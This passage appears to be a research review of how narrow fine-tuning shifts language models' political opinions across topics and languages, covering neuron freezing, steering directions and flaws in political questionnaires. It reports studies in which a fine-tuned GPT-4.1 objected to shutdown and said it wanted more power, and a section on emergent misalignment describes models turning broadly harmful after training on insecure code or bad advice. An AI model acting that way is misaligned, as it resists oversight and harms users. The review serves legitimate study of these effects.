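Graham and colleagues recommend prompting as a cheap way to preview the effects of fine-tuning. They tested it on data from another project, whose researchers had trained GPT-4.1 to claim to be conscious. Across 20 related attitudes, such as objecting to being shut down, the fine-tuned model expressed the attitude 31.5 per cent of the time on average, and the prompted model 27.4 per cent. The two differed more on some individual attitudes. For example, the fine-tuned model said it wanted more power in 51 per cent of answers, and the prompted model in 87 per cent.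 With right-leaning economics answers, prompting showed almost no spread to other topics, but fine-tuning moved the model right on every topic tested.

### Other tests of the same models

GPT-4.1 had judged the answers of its own fine-tuned copies, so the researchers repeated the measurement without a judge. They turned the topics into 159 choices between a left-leaning and a right-leaning option. The right-leaning economics model picked the left-leaning option 23 per cent of the time, the balanced model 60 per cent and the left-leaning model 84 per cent. The left-leaning model picked the left-leaning option every time on criminal justice.

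The gap between the models looks much larger in the forced choices than in the judged answers, partly because a forced choice counts a slight preference as much as a strong one. Fine-tuning on right-leaning economics answers moved Gemma only 0.04 in the judged test but 0.18 in the forced choices. Before fine-tuning, Gemma scored left of centre in the judged test but picked the right-leaning option in 61 per cent of the forced choices.

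The effect was small on OpinionQA, the set of Pew questions with real survey answers. Graham and colleagues subtracted each model's agreement with Republicans from its agreement with Democrats, so a positive score means its answers are closer to Democrats'. The original GPT-4.1 scored +0.05. Fine-tuning on right-leaning economics answers lowered the score to +0.01, and fine-tuning on left-leaning ones raised it to +0.07. The conservative music set had the largest effect, lowering the score to −0.06.

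The change after right-leaning economics training came entirely from greater agreement with Republican voters, which rose from 0.66 to 0.70. Agreement with Democratic voters stayed at 0.71.

The shift was also uneven across subjects. On questions about guns, the left-leaning economics model scored +0.21 and the right-leaning one −0.03. On race, the two scored within 0.01 of each other. Yet the right-leaning model had given some of its most extreme answers to open-ended questions about racial and religious groups. Either the multiple-choice questions missed a real change, or the extreme answers come from a writing style that has little effect when the model only picks a letter.

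Fine-tuning did not damage the models' general abilities. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, every politically fine-tuned model scored within 1 percentage point of the original model's 94.6 per cent.

### Mixing in ordinary examples

A developer who wants to train a model on narrow material without changing its politics might mix in general examples. Graham and colleagues tried a 1:1 mixture, using general examples about programming, productivity and practical tasks. This halved the leftward shift and almost removed the rightward one, which fell to an average of 0.02 and remained significant only on the environment and on science and technology.

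The researchers attribute this difference to the original model's lean, arguing that dilution weakens the effect of training more when the training goes against that lean. Writing style may also contribute, because the balanced set suggests that some of the rightward shift comes from the academic style, which ordinary assistant answers would weaken directly.

Mixing also reduced extreme answers. In a later run on the right-wing prompts, the original model scored 0.14, the right-leaning economics model 0.40 and the mixed version 0.22. The paper reports that mixing did not change extremity on the left, but this is based on the same right-wing prompts, where the left-leaning model was already as safe as the original. The researchers did not rerun the left-wing prompts, so the effect of mixing on left-wing extremism is unknown.

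The label "1:1" refers to the number of examples. The general answers were longer, so they made up roughly 60 per cent of the text by the paper's token counts. No other ratio was tested, and this one gave only partial protection. More general data might give more protection, but would require more training.

### Sports teams

In Terry's experiment, every training example asked for the model's favourite sports team, and every answer was just a name, such as "Clemson football", with no argument. Terry trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 99 teams from the American South and another copy on 98 teams from coastal states.

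He then asked the models nine questions, such as how much they supported gay marriage or the Second Amendment, to be answered with a single digit from 0 to 9. He recorded the probabilities of the five most likely replies instead of sampling answers. On eight of the nine questions, the original model put more than 95 per cent of the probability on one digit. The fine-tuned models spread it over several digits, and on some questions the centre of the distribution moved by several points. The original model rated its support for the immigration enforcement agency ICE at 5, while both fine-tuned models often gave 0. The original almost always gave gay marriage a 9, while the fine-tuned models occasionally gave it a 1.

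The shifts were politically inconsistent. Both models rated the Second Amendment higher than the original model did, which is usually a conservative position, and also rated abortion higher, which is usually a liberal one.

Terry also asked the models to explain each of their most unusual ratings 50 times. Some explanations supported the rating, while others contradicted it or said the model had meant to give a different one. One explanation of a 9 for abortion was a meaningless sentence about taco ingredients. The original model almost always gave sensible justifications for its own ratings.

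These models could count as having changed on many topics, because the definition of breadth requires only a reliable difference from the original. But they fail the comparison of opposites, since the Southern and coastal sets moved the model in much the same way. The cause is therefore more likely something the sets share than their differences. Terry suggests that both sets may have taught the model to state opinions, which the original normally denies having, or that training may have made its answers noisier.

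Several differences could explain why economics answers moved models in a clear direction and team names did not:

- **Content.** An economics answer contains reasons and values that a model can apply elsewhere, and even the conservative music answers sometimes give reasons. A team name gives only a location, and its link to politics is weak. Some states, such as Florida and Georgia, are both coastal and Southern, and Terry doesn't describe excluding them from either set.
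- **Variety.** The economics sets had 200 different questions. The sports sets repeated one question about 100 times, with answers a few words long.
- **Damage to the model.** The economics models kept their mathematical ability and wrote fluently. The sports models often didn't make sense. Terry's learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, was 20 times the one used for Gemma. The models differ, so this comparison is rough, but such large updates on such repetitive data could well have made the model less coherent.
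- **Measurement.** Nine one-digit ratings are much more exposed to noise than hundreds of full answers.

No experiment has varied the training content and the procedure one at a time. Training Qwen on the economics answers with Terry's settings, or on team names with gentler settings, would show which mattered more. Training on neutral answers in the same format, such as favourite colours, would show how much training on any one-line preferences changes political ratings.

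### From English to other languages

A shift can also spread to languages absent from the training data. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) trained two small chat models in English and tested them in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian.

Before any fine-tuning, six models showed few differences in opinion between languages, though their answers in German, Spanish and Italian were somewhat more favourable to environmental protection than those in English. A model whose answers agree across languages could have one set of opinions for all of them, or separate opinions in each that happen to coincide. Changing the opinions in one language and checking the others can distinguish these possibilities.

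Weeber and colleagues took 5,000 left-leaning and 5,000 right-leaning statements from the election manifestos of parties in seven English-speaking countries. They asked for agreement or disagreement with each statement in both answer orders, which made 20,000 examples. They used DPO to train the left-wing version to prefer agreeing with left-leaning statements and disagreeing with right-leaning ones, and the right-wing version to prefer the reverse. The models were Phi-3.5, with about 3 billion weights, and Llama 3.1, with 8 billion.

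The test used 239 statements from European voter questionnaires, grouped into eight policy issues. The models moved in the intended direction on most issues. Right-wing training shifted them further than left-wing training because they had started on the left. The shifts were almost the same in all five languages. After training, Phi-3.5 showed no significant differences between languages, and Llama 3.1 showed one, on the welfare state after right-wing training.

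The shifts did not differ significantly between languages, but this doesn't prove they were identical, especially as some issues had fewer than 20 statements. Still, training in English clearly shifted opinions in the other four languages, which should not have happened if the opinions in each language were separate.

The trained models became less reliable outside English. They gave usable answers 96 per cent of the time in English but only 87 per cent in French and Spanish, compared with at least 98 per cent in all three languages for the unmodified models. Part of that drop may come from averaging over different sets of models, since the figures before training cover all six. Weeber and colleagues suggest that the trained models may sometimes have answered in English, which their scoring could not count as agreement or disagreement in the language of the question.

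The models also wrote short opinionated texts. In these, nearly all the models still leaned left, including those trained to the right, which leaned left the least. The training had therefore changed what the models agreed with more than what they wrote. This may be because every training example asked for agreement or disagreement, as the main test did.

This experiment trained and tested the models on the same policy issues, so it shows that a shift spreads across languages, but not whether it spreads across topics. It remains untested whether training a model on English answers about economics would change its German answers about prisons.

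The result may not hold for every pair of languages, because all five in the study are Western European languages with plenty of training text. When Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2 on Chinese state media, the slant it learned was weaker in other languages than in Chinese. But they used running text in a language the model had seen little of, whereas Weeber and colleagues used example answers in English, which dominates most models' training. A shift may transfer more easily from English to other languages than the reverse, but testing that would require training on the same examples in each language and measuring the shift in the other.

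## Why training on one topic moves the others

Fine-tuning a model on economics answers can also shift what it writes about prisons, health care and history. Researchers have proposed three explanations. One is that people with a given view on taxes tend to have certain views on crime, so these opinions appear together in the text the model learned from. Another is that fine-tuning makes the model write like the sort of person who would give the example answers, including that person's opinions on other subjects. The third is that the model may use some of the same internal components for every political topic, so adjusting them for one topic changes its answers on the others.

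These explanations are compatible. A model might have shared political components because certain opinions tend to appear together in human writing. But the explanations predict different patterns of spread, and researchers have tested the shared-components explanation much more thoroughly than the other two.

### Opinions that go together in text

In American writing, someone who opposes gun control often wants lower taxes and less immigration. A model that learns this pattern predicts text better, because an article's opening lines about guns help it predict what the article says about taxes. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) summarises evidence that models learn such patterns, and argues that they can infer plausible beliefs and choices from a person's circumstances.

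If this explains the spread, a model's shifts should follow the correlations between opinions in the population. Training a model on opinions about guns should change its views on immigration a lot if people's views on the two are closely linked, and barely change its views on a subject where gun owners and their opponents agree. A direct test would compare survey correlations with the shifts from training on each topic separately. Nobody seems to have published such a test. A stricter test would remove the link between two opinions from a small model's pretraining text, then fine-tune the model on one opinion and measure the other.

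The evidence is mixed. Putting left-leaning economics examples in the prompt was enough to move GPT-4.1 to the left on other subjects, but right-leaning examples had almost no effect on those subjects, even though conservative opinions also go together in human writing. Training Llama-2 on right-leaning immigration views moved it slightly to the left on guns, although American conservatives usually lean right on both topics.

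### The kind of person who would say it

If fine-tuning makes a model imitate a type of person, how the change spreads to other topics should depend on the voice of the training answers as well as their political side. A free-market economist and a country music fan may both be conservative, but they wouldn't agree about everything. Fine-tuning could also produce combinations of opinions that don't fit on a single left-right scale.

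Graham and colleagues found some signs of this when they read a sample of their models' answers. The model trained on right-leaning economics engaged with claims about race and intelligence when a prompt put them in academic terms, but it resisted conspiracy theories. The model trained on snobbery about classical music took right-wing positions on race and transgender people and left-leaning ones on the environment. A model trained on false food-safety advice agreed with claims that challenged the mainstream, whether they came from the left or the right, which a simple move along a left-right scale would not produce. The researchers present these observations as support for a partial explanation.

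Training data can suggest what kind of person is speaking without containing any opinions. Terry describes an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were living in that century. If the models in his own sports experiment were imitating speakers in this way, the Southern and coastal models should have had different politics. They didn't, but this is only weak evidence against imitation, because damage from training may explain the result.

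Telling a model which character to play reproduces the effects of fine-tuning poorly. When the aim was a model that claims to be conscious, a prompt describing that character produced the related attitudes 82.3 per cent of the time, compared with 31.5 per cent after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may still lead the model to infer a character, because the one its training answers suggest may differ from the one an experimenter describes. A better test would look for the character inside the fine-tuned model using a persona vector, which is the average difference in a model's internal activity between when it displays a trait and when it doesn't. Graham and colleagues recommend using persona vectors to check whether a single identity explains the spread, but they haven't run that test.

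### Neurons shared by every topic

Each layer of a language model has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The feed-forward part processes each token's representation separately and contains thousands of units called neurons. Each neuron produces a number, called its activation, for every token in the text.

Jiayi Zhang and colleagues looked for neurons with a political role in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*. They used four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion weights. For each of the six IDEOINST topics, they fine-tuned one copy of each model on the left-leaning answers and another on the right-leaning ones. They then ran the same questions and answers through both copies and compared every neuron's activations. The score for neuron i is

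Sᵢ = √( Σ (aᵢ,right − aᵢ,left)² / T )

where a is the neuron's activation at one token of an answer, the sum covers all the answer tokens, and T is their number. A neuron that behaves the same way in both copies scores zero.

For each topic, the researchers kept the 5 per cent of neurons with the highest scores. They called a neuron general if it was on the list for all six topics, and topic-specific if it was on a topic's list but not on all six. About 4.35 per cent of all neurons were general, and about 0.65 per cent were topic-specific for each topic. So about 87 per cent of the neurons that differed most on any one topic were on the list for every topic. If the lists were random, almost no neurons would be on all six.

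That large overlap may not be political. The score doesn't adjust for how much a neuron's activation normally varies, so a neuron with large activations could make every list regardless of the training topic. Comparing two copies trained on opposite answers to non-political questions would show how many of the same neurons appear. The label "topic-specific" is also too narrow, because the group includes neurons that made the list for five of the six topics.

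Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons affect the model's answers, using a method called activation patching. They asked the right-leaning copy a political question and recorded the activations of the chosen neurons. While the original model answered the same question, they replaced only those neurons' activations with the recorded ones. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled the answers as left or right.

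Patching the general neurons moved the original model to the right across topics. Patching the neurons specific to one topic moved the model considerably on that topic and only a little on the others, perhaps because the topics overlap slightly in the data. The pattern was similar in all four models.

Some rightward movement is unsurprising, since the activations came from a model that already gave right-leaning answers. The difference between the two groups of neurons is more informative, but the general group is nearly seven times as large, which may explain some of its wider effect. The researchers also patched only from right-leaning copies, so they didn't show that the same neurons carry a shift to the left.

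### Freezing the shared neurons

If general neurons spread the shift, preventing them from changing should contain it. Zhang and colleagues' method, InhibitFT, identifies the general neurons and then fine-tunes the model while holding those neurons' output weights and biases fixed.

They measured the spread by squaring the shift on each of the five untrained topics, averaging the squares and taking the square root. The result is in points on a lean scale from −1 to +1. Because of the squaring, a topic that moves left after right-leaning training also counts as spread. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights after right-leaning training, the only direction tested.

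| Topic trained on | Ordinary fine-tuning | General neurons frozen | Random neurons frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and guns | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Race | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Economy | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Immigration | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Science | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

Freezing the general neurons reduced the spread in every row of the table, while freezing random neurons did not. The model still shifted on the topic it was trained on. These results are the best evidence that the general neurons contribute to the spread, because they come from fine-tuning itself.

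The paper reports an average reduction of 20 per cent. In three of the four models, this matches a fall of about 0.20 points on the lean scale, not a fifth of the spread. The reductions calculated from the paper's tables are 33 to 40 per cent of the spread under ordinary fine-tuning. The method is therefore more effective than the 20 per cent figure suggests, but 60 to 67 per cent of the spread remains.

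The remaining spread could have several causes. The method leaves the attention part of each layer free to change, and attention may carry its own political lean. The method also fixes only what a frozen neuron passes on when it is active, so training can still affect when the neuron becomes active by changing earlier layers. Or the model may learn the same general lean through other neurons when the usual ones are frozen.

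The last possibility would help explain why freezing more neurons eventually increased the spread. The researchers repeated the experiment with cut-offs from 2.5 to 25 per cent. A higher cut-off freezes more neurons, including all those frozen at a lower one. After training on crime, the spread in Llama 3.1 fell from 0.61 at 2.5 per cent to 0.42 at 7.5 per cent, then rose to 0.70 at 25 per cent. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that a high cut-off no longer separates general neurons from topic-specific ones. But if the spread came only from a fixed set of general neurons, freezing additional neurons shouldn't bring it back. It might come back if freezing the topic-specific neurons forces training to use other components that several topics share.

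### A political direction inside the model

Other researchers have looked for patterns across a whole layer rather than in individual neurons. After each layer, Llama 3.1 8B represents a token as a list of 4,096 numbers. A direction is a set of weights, one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a single score. If the model represents politics along one direction, the score for that direction should differ between left-wing and right-wing text.

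In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Wendy Tam searched for such a direction using 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. At every layer, she trained a simple classifier to predict the author's party from the model's internal numbers. Classifiers for the early layers did little better than chance, but from layer 14 onwards they correctly ranked more than 92 per cent of pairs made up of one Republican and one Democratic tweet. The layer 18 classifier ranked 94.5 per cent of pairs correctly (an AUC of 0.945), and 93.5 per cent on tweets kept out of training. When Tam asked the model to name the author's party, it was right only 64.4 per cent of the time, partly because many tweets have no political content.

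The direction may not be a pure left-right scale. A simpler version, drawn from the average Democratic tweet to the average Republican one, reached an AUC of only 0.715, which Tam takes as a sign that the model represents partisanship along more than one dimension. She also broke the layer's activity into narrower features. One responded to Republican complaints about tax collection, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy policy, and another to Democratic language about voting rights. The classifier can therefore do well partly by recognising which subjects each party tends to discuss. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) treats this mixing of political concepts as a problem and looks for a separate direction for each one.

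Tam then steered the model by pushing its activity along the direction while it wrote. She tested 150 prompts with pushes equal to 15 to 30 per cent of the activity's overall size. The model continued a sentence about Medicare for All by praising universal coverage when pushed left and by predicting a nightmare for taxpayers when pushed right. Its answers to some prompts without explicit politics changed too. When asked where to move in the United States, it suggested cities such as Portland and Seattle when pushed left, and Oklahoma City and Omaha when pushed right. The pushes hardly changed its advice about cars.

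Tam reports these effects through examples, without a score for political lean, and some of the examples don't fit the pattern. The model opposed repealing Obamacare whichever way it was pushed. After the direction was removed, the model still gave a conservative completion about Medicare for All and liberal ones on other subjects, so it must also encode political content elsewhere.

*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* gives a more systematic measurement. Gurgurov and colleagues tested several models' opinions in 14 languages, but steered only Llama 3.1 8B, in five of those languages. They chose the 256 attention heads, a quarter of the total, that best distinguished liberal from conservative English texts. For each head, they calculated the difference between its average outputs on the two kinds of text, then added a multiple of that difference to its output while the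 model answered the Political Compass Test.

The English-based directions moved the model towards the intended side with all 11 wordings of the English prompt. They also shifted its answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. This fits the finding that fine-tuning in English changes opinions in other languages, and suggests that the languages share some political components.

But the push was 25 times the normal variation of each head's output along its direction. In Turkish, steering one way left about 33 of the 62 statements without a usable answer, compared with fewer than one before. The experiment shows that a large disturbance to these heads can change the model's political answers, but not that the model normally relies on these heads to form them.

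### What steering says about fine-tuning

Steering can shift a model's answers on many subjects by changing one part of its activity, so a broad political shift doesn't require a separate change for each topic. But this doesn't establish how fine-tuning produces its shifts. It could move the model along the direction Tam found, change each topic separately, or do some of both.

To test whether the political direction explains the spread, an experimenter could fine-tune Llama 3.1 on right-leaning economics and measure how far its activity moves along that direction when it answers questions about prisons. If the direction does explain the spread, the topics with the largest movement should also have the largest shifts in opinion, and cancelling the movement should return the prison answers to what they were before the fine-tuning. Tam suggests using her method to evaluate targeted fine-tuning,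 but she didn't test any fine-tuned models. Zhang and colleagues' freezing experiment comes closest to such a test, and it removed only part of the spread.

### The parallel with emergent misalignment

Some other kinds of fine-tuning also have effects far beyond their subject. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with security flaws, and the models then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Later studies produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and other narrow data.

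Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, asked why a model trained on bad medical advice doesn't just learn to give bad medical advice. They found that it can learn the narrow behaviour, but general misalignment is "measurably more stable and more efficient". An efficient solution here fits the training data well with a small change to the weights, and a stable one still fits when those weights are disturbed slightly.

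To produce a narrowly misaligned model, the researchers had to add a penalty to the training. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a post about the project, describes using the Kullback-Leibler divergence to keep the model's behaviour in other domains close to the original. The total loss has the form

L = L(medical answers) + λ · KL(original model, trained model)

where the second term compares the two models' answers outside medicine and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The resulting models gave bad medical advice but answered general questions normally.

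A commenter on the post suggested that the broad solution might be easier because a change of personality applies to every input, whereas a narrow rule also requires the model to detect when the rule applies. The same reasoning works for politics. A model can fit right-leaning economics answers by arguing from the right on every subject or only on economics. If the training set contains no other subjects, nothing in it penalises the broader habit.

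This account of political spread is plausible but untested. Nobody seems to have compared how stable and efficient broad and narrow political shifts are, or used a similar penalty to keep a model's views on abortion and crime fixed while training it on economics. Graham and colleagues mixed in ordinary assistant data, but this is a weaker constraint because examples about programming have little direct effect on political answers.

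The reason emergent misalignment generalises so broadly is also contested, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how similar each test prompt was to the training prompts in the original model's internal activity. The less similar a prompt was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They chose the layer with the strongest correlation for each combination, which makes the average look stronger, but the pattern held across many layers. They argue that the spread is neither a change of personality nor the work of one general direction. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, a separate group, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), similarly found that they could predict a model's later alignment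 scores from its activity before fine-tuning.

If political shifts worked this way, training on economics should have the most effect on the subjects closest to it. Some results fit, including evidence that shifts shrink as questions get further in meaning from the training data. But training on right-leaning economics moved GPT-4.1's opinions further on criminal justice than on the environment, which seems closer to economics, and training on conservative taste in music also moved opinions on criminal justice a long way. Opinions on some topics may be easier to move than others. Researchers would need to measure the distances between topics inside the model to be sure, since two subjects that seem unrelated to a reader may be close together there.

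Li and colleagues also found that rewriting advice as computer code, or code as advice, cut the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5 per cent, even though the content stayed the same. In one model, the internal directions from training on bad medical advice and bad financial advice were very similar (0.77, where 1 means identical), but those from bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Using the insecure-code direction to correct the model trained on bad medical advice made that model worse. By analogy, a political direction found in congressional tweets might not be the one that changes when a model learns from economics answers or musical tastes.

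Even the length of the answers can distort the results. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but much of this effect depended on differences in length between the sets of answers. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Political experiments could have the same problem. Length may partly explain why Terry's very short answers moved his models in no clear political direction.

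## Whether the opinion moved or only the test score

Fine-tuning changes other things about a model's answers besides which side they take, and any of these changes can move the lean score. Suppose an experimenter asks a model whether the government should raise taxes on high incomes. The invented answers below show four ways fine-tuning could move the score to the right.

| What changed | Answer before training | Answer after training |
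|---|---|---|
| Position | Yes. High earners can afford it, and schools need the money. | No. Higher taxes discourage people from working and investing. |
| Tone or vocabulary | Yes. High earners can afford it, and schools need the money. | Yes, but hard-working taxpayers deserve to see every dollar spent responsibly. |
| Habit of declining | As an AI, I don't have political opinions. | No. Higher taxes discourage people from working and investing. |
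| Coherence | Yes. High earners can afford it, and schools need the money. | No, because the rich should pay far more than they do now. |

In the second row, the model still supports the tax, but a model judge might label the answer neutral or right because it sounds conservative. In the third row, the model has gained a position rather than changed one. In the last row, a program that reads only the first word would record a move to the right, although the rest of the answer supports the left-wing position.

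All four are real changes in what the model writes, and users might care about any of them, but only the first is what people usually mean by changing a model's opinion. To show that the opinion changed, an experimenter needs evidence that the model takes the new side however the question is asked.

### Neutral training data also moves the score

Kamal and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning changes a model's political scores even when the training data isn't about politics. They used four open chat models (versions of Llama 3, Mistral, Falcon 3 and Gemma 3) and eight datasets, one neutral and one political for each of four tasks.

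| Task | Neutral data | Political data |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Film reviews, labelled by sentiment | News articles, labelled left, centre or right |
| Conversation | General conversations | US voters' conversations with language models about politics |
| Question answering | Mathematics problems | Political question-and-answer sessions |
| Summarisation | Scientific papers | Political news |

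With the four originals, this made 36 models. The researchers planned to give each model the Political Compass Test 80 times, using ten wordings of the instruction and eight combinations of the settings that control how a model picks its words. They threw out 187 of the 2,880 tests because some retrained models didn't answer every statement, which left 2,693.

Counting both axes, fine-tuning on neutral data moved the scores significantly in 26 of 32 comparisons, and fine-tuning on political data did so in 24. Some of the shifts from neutral data were large. Training Mistral to summarise scientific papers moved its economic score by 4.28 points on the 20-point axis, while training it to summarise political news moved the score by 2.36. Kamal and colleagues point out that people don't change their politics after reading mathematical formulae, so they doubt that the test is a valid measure of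 a model's political bias.

The result was similar on a second questionnaire, 8 Values, which has four axes, though there the political data had a small lead. It produced significant shifts in 52 of 64 comparisons, against 45 for the neutral data.

The paper's appendix suggests that most of the political datasets weren't slanted, so these results don't count heavily against the claim that slanted data causes political shifts. The news articles included left, right and centre, and the models learned to label them rather than agree with them. The appendix mentions no lean in the question-and-answer sessions or the news summaries. Only the voter conversations may have had one, since support for the right fell among the voters who took part.

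The experiment therefore compares political subjects with other subjects, not one-sided data with balanced data. It shows that a shift after fine-tuning is not by itself evidence that slanted data caused it, but it can't test whether slanted data has an effect of its own.

Kamal and colleagues also write that the models' scores change independently of the content they train on, which is a stronger claim than their results support. They counted how often the scores moved, not where they ended up. On the social axis, copies of a model trained on neutral and political content differed significantly in at least 13 of 16 comparisons. For example, training on general conversations moved Llama 3's social score by 0.77 points, and training on political conversations moved it by 1.48 points the other way. The subject matter could explain the gap, but so could differences in style or length between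 the datasets.

Training on the political data did not shift scores in a consistent direction either. Learning to classify news articles moved the economic scores of Llama 3 and Mistral one way and Gemma's the other.

The study probably overstates how certain its smaller shifts are. The settings for picking words hardly affected the scores, so the 80 tests of each model are closer to ten results repeated eight times. The researchers also trained only one copy of each model on nearly every dataset. To justify this, they compared three copies trained from different random starting points, but they compared the quality of the models' summaries, not their political scores. One of Falcon's quality scores was still 0.20 in one run and 0.48 in another, so some of the political shifts may be accidents of a single training run.

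### The same question in other words

Kamal and colleagues took their ten wordings from *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024), the best-known criticism of political tests for language models. Röttger and colleagues gave the Political Compass Test to ten chat models, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and changed one feature of the test at a time.

The first was whether the prompt forced a choice. When the prompt offered the four options without requiring one, all the models often failed to choose. Mistral's first 7-billion-parameter chat model gave valid answers most often, to 76 per cent of the statements, while three of the four GPT models gave no valid answers.

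The researchers then added pressure to the prompts, and the strongest version claimed that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die if the model didn't take a side. Under pressure, GPT-3.5 usually took a side and GPT-4 almost never did. The Llama 2 models followed plain instructions to take a side but stopped answering once the prompt contained threats. A side that a model takes only under this sort of pressure is weak evidence of how it normally behaves.

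Small changes in the prompt's wording also shifted the scores. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social axis when the prompt asked how it "perceives" each statement. When told to "state" its opinion, it scored −3.2 and −4.4, further towards the libertarian left. Across ten such wordings, it gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral did so on 14. Both models stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant under all ten wordings, so the wording mainly affected how strongly they leaned that way.

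Finally, Röttger and colleagues asked the two models to write freely, for instance in a blog post, but to take a clear side. On about a third of the statements (19 for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral), the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice test but mostly disagreed when writing freely. Neither model shifted from disagreement to agreement on any statement. In a sample of 200 written answers, 79 per cent disagreed with the statement. The written format may have made the models more inclined to disagree, whatever the politics of the statement.

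Those models date from 2023, and Röttger and colleagues thought future models might give more stable answers. The later evidence is mixed. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) reports that smaller models sometimes changed their vote on a parliamentary motion when the prompt changed, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini were highly stable. GPT-3.5 was the less stable of the two models in the 2024 experiment, so the kind of question may matter as much as the model. A motion makes a specific proposal, whereas the Political Compass Test includes vague statements such as "all authority should be questioned".

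*Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025) reports a mean variance of 0.068 per statement across five prompts and calls this low sensitivity. That is a standard deviation of about 0.26, which isn't small if the agreement scale runs from 0 to 1. In 2026, Debevc and colleagues tested each of their Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models under 300 combinations of test conditions. The scores depended strongly on the wording of the instructions, the language, the answer format and whether the model was asked to reason in free text before choosing.

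*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* acknowledges the test's limits but uses it anyway. It argues that different questionnaires agree on the direction of a model's lean, citing Rozado's work, and that the fixed format makes large comparisons practical. These are reasonable grounds for claiming that a model leans left, but weaker grounds for claiming that it moved by one or two points.

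A before-and-after comparison can still be valid when scores depend on wording. If a wording moves the score 1 point to the left both before and after training, subtracting one score from the other cancels the effect. But fine-tuning can change how a model responds to the wording. In Kamal and colleagues' tests, the size of the shift depended significantly on the wording for Gemma and Mistral, though not for Llama 3 or Falcon. An experimenter who used only one wording could have found a much larger or smaller shift by choosing another.

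### Models that stop declining

Most political questionnaires have no way to record that a model won't take a side. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Jasmin Wachter and colleagues measured models' refusal to take a side separately from their political lean. They used item response theory, a method from psychological testing that simultaneously estimates the properties of the questions and of the respondents.

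They needed reference points for the left and right ends of their scale, so they made a liberal and a conservative version of GPT-3.5 and of a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion weights. Each version and each unmodified original responded 105 times, in free text, to each of 105 statements on subjects such as taxes, abortion and patriotism. Another model, Mistral Small, sorted the responses into four levels of agreement, plus a category for declining to answer.

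The first stage of the analysis models the probability of declining as

P(decline) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

where θ is the model's general tendency to decline, β is the tendency at which it would decline that statement half the time, and α is how sharply the statement separates models that decline from models that don't. With β = 0 and α = 2, a model with θ = 1 declines 88 per cent of the time and one with θ = −1 declines 12 per cent of the time. The second stage uses only the responses that took a side. It places each model on a left-right scale and doesn't assume that the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" is equally large for every statement.

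| Base model | Unmodified | Liberal version | Conservative version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92.6% declined | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion weights) | 55.0% declined | 3.5% | 12.6% |

When a model declines to answer this much less often, its lean score can shift a lot even if it never changes sides. Suppose unmodified GPT-3.5 and the liberal version both chose the left side whenever they took one. If declining counts as 0, the lean score goes from −0.07 to nearly −1. The only change would be that the model took a side more often, but a reader would conclude that it had moved far to the left.

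Fine-tuning may have contributed little to this change. Wachter and colleagues trained their models on at most a few dozen examples, and only 16 for the liberal Llama. During testing, they also used the system prompt to tell the partisan versions to reflect progressive or conservative values, but told the original models only that they were conversational assistants. The paper's appendix attributes most of the political effect to the system prompt. Testing the partisan versions with the neutral prompt, and the originals with the partisan prompts, would have separated the effect of fine-tuning from that of the prompt.

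Wachter and colleagues conclude that ordinary chat models are much less biased than earlier studies claimed, because the unmodified models declined so often and otherwise scored between the two partisan versions. But a model can decline to give an opinion and still favour one side. When Röttger and colleagues read 100 of the responses that hadn't picked an option, 95 included a statement that the model couldn't express an opinion, yet 22 gave arguments for only one side. The conclusion is also based on a GPT model from 2022 and a very small Llama, so it provides little evidence about larger current models.

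The study does establish that how often a model declines to answer should be measured separately. Forcing an answer hides refusals, and so does discarding incomplete tests, as Kamal and colleagues did. The study also suggests a possible reason why neutral data affects political scores. Training on film reviews or mathematics teaches a model to give a direct answer every time, and that habit could carry over to political statements. Nobody has tested this, though Terry suggested something similar about his models trained on sports teams.

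### How far the usual replies go

Researchers who believe fine-tuning changes political positions can cite experiments in which opposite training sets produced opposite shifts. This is strong evidence that the slant of the data matters. Kamal and colleagues' experiment did not include such a comparison.

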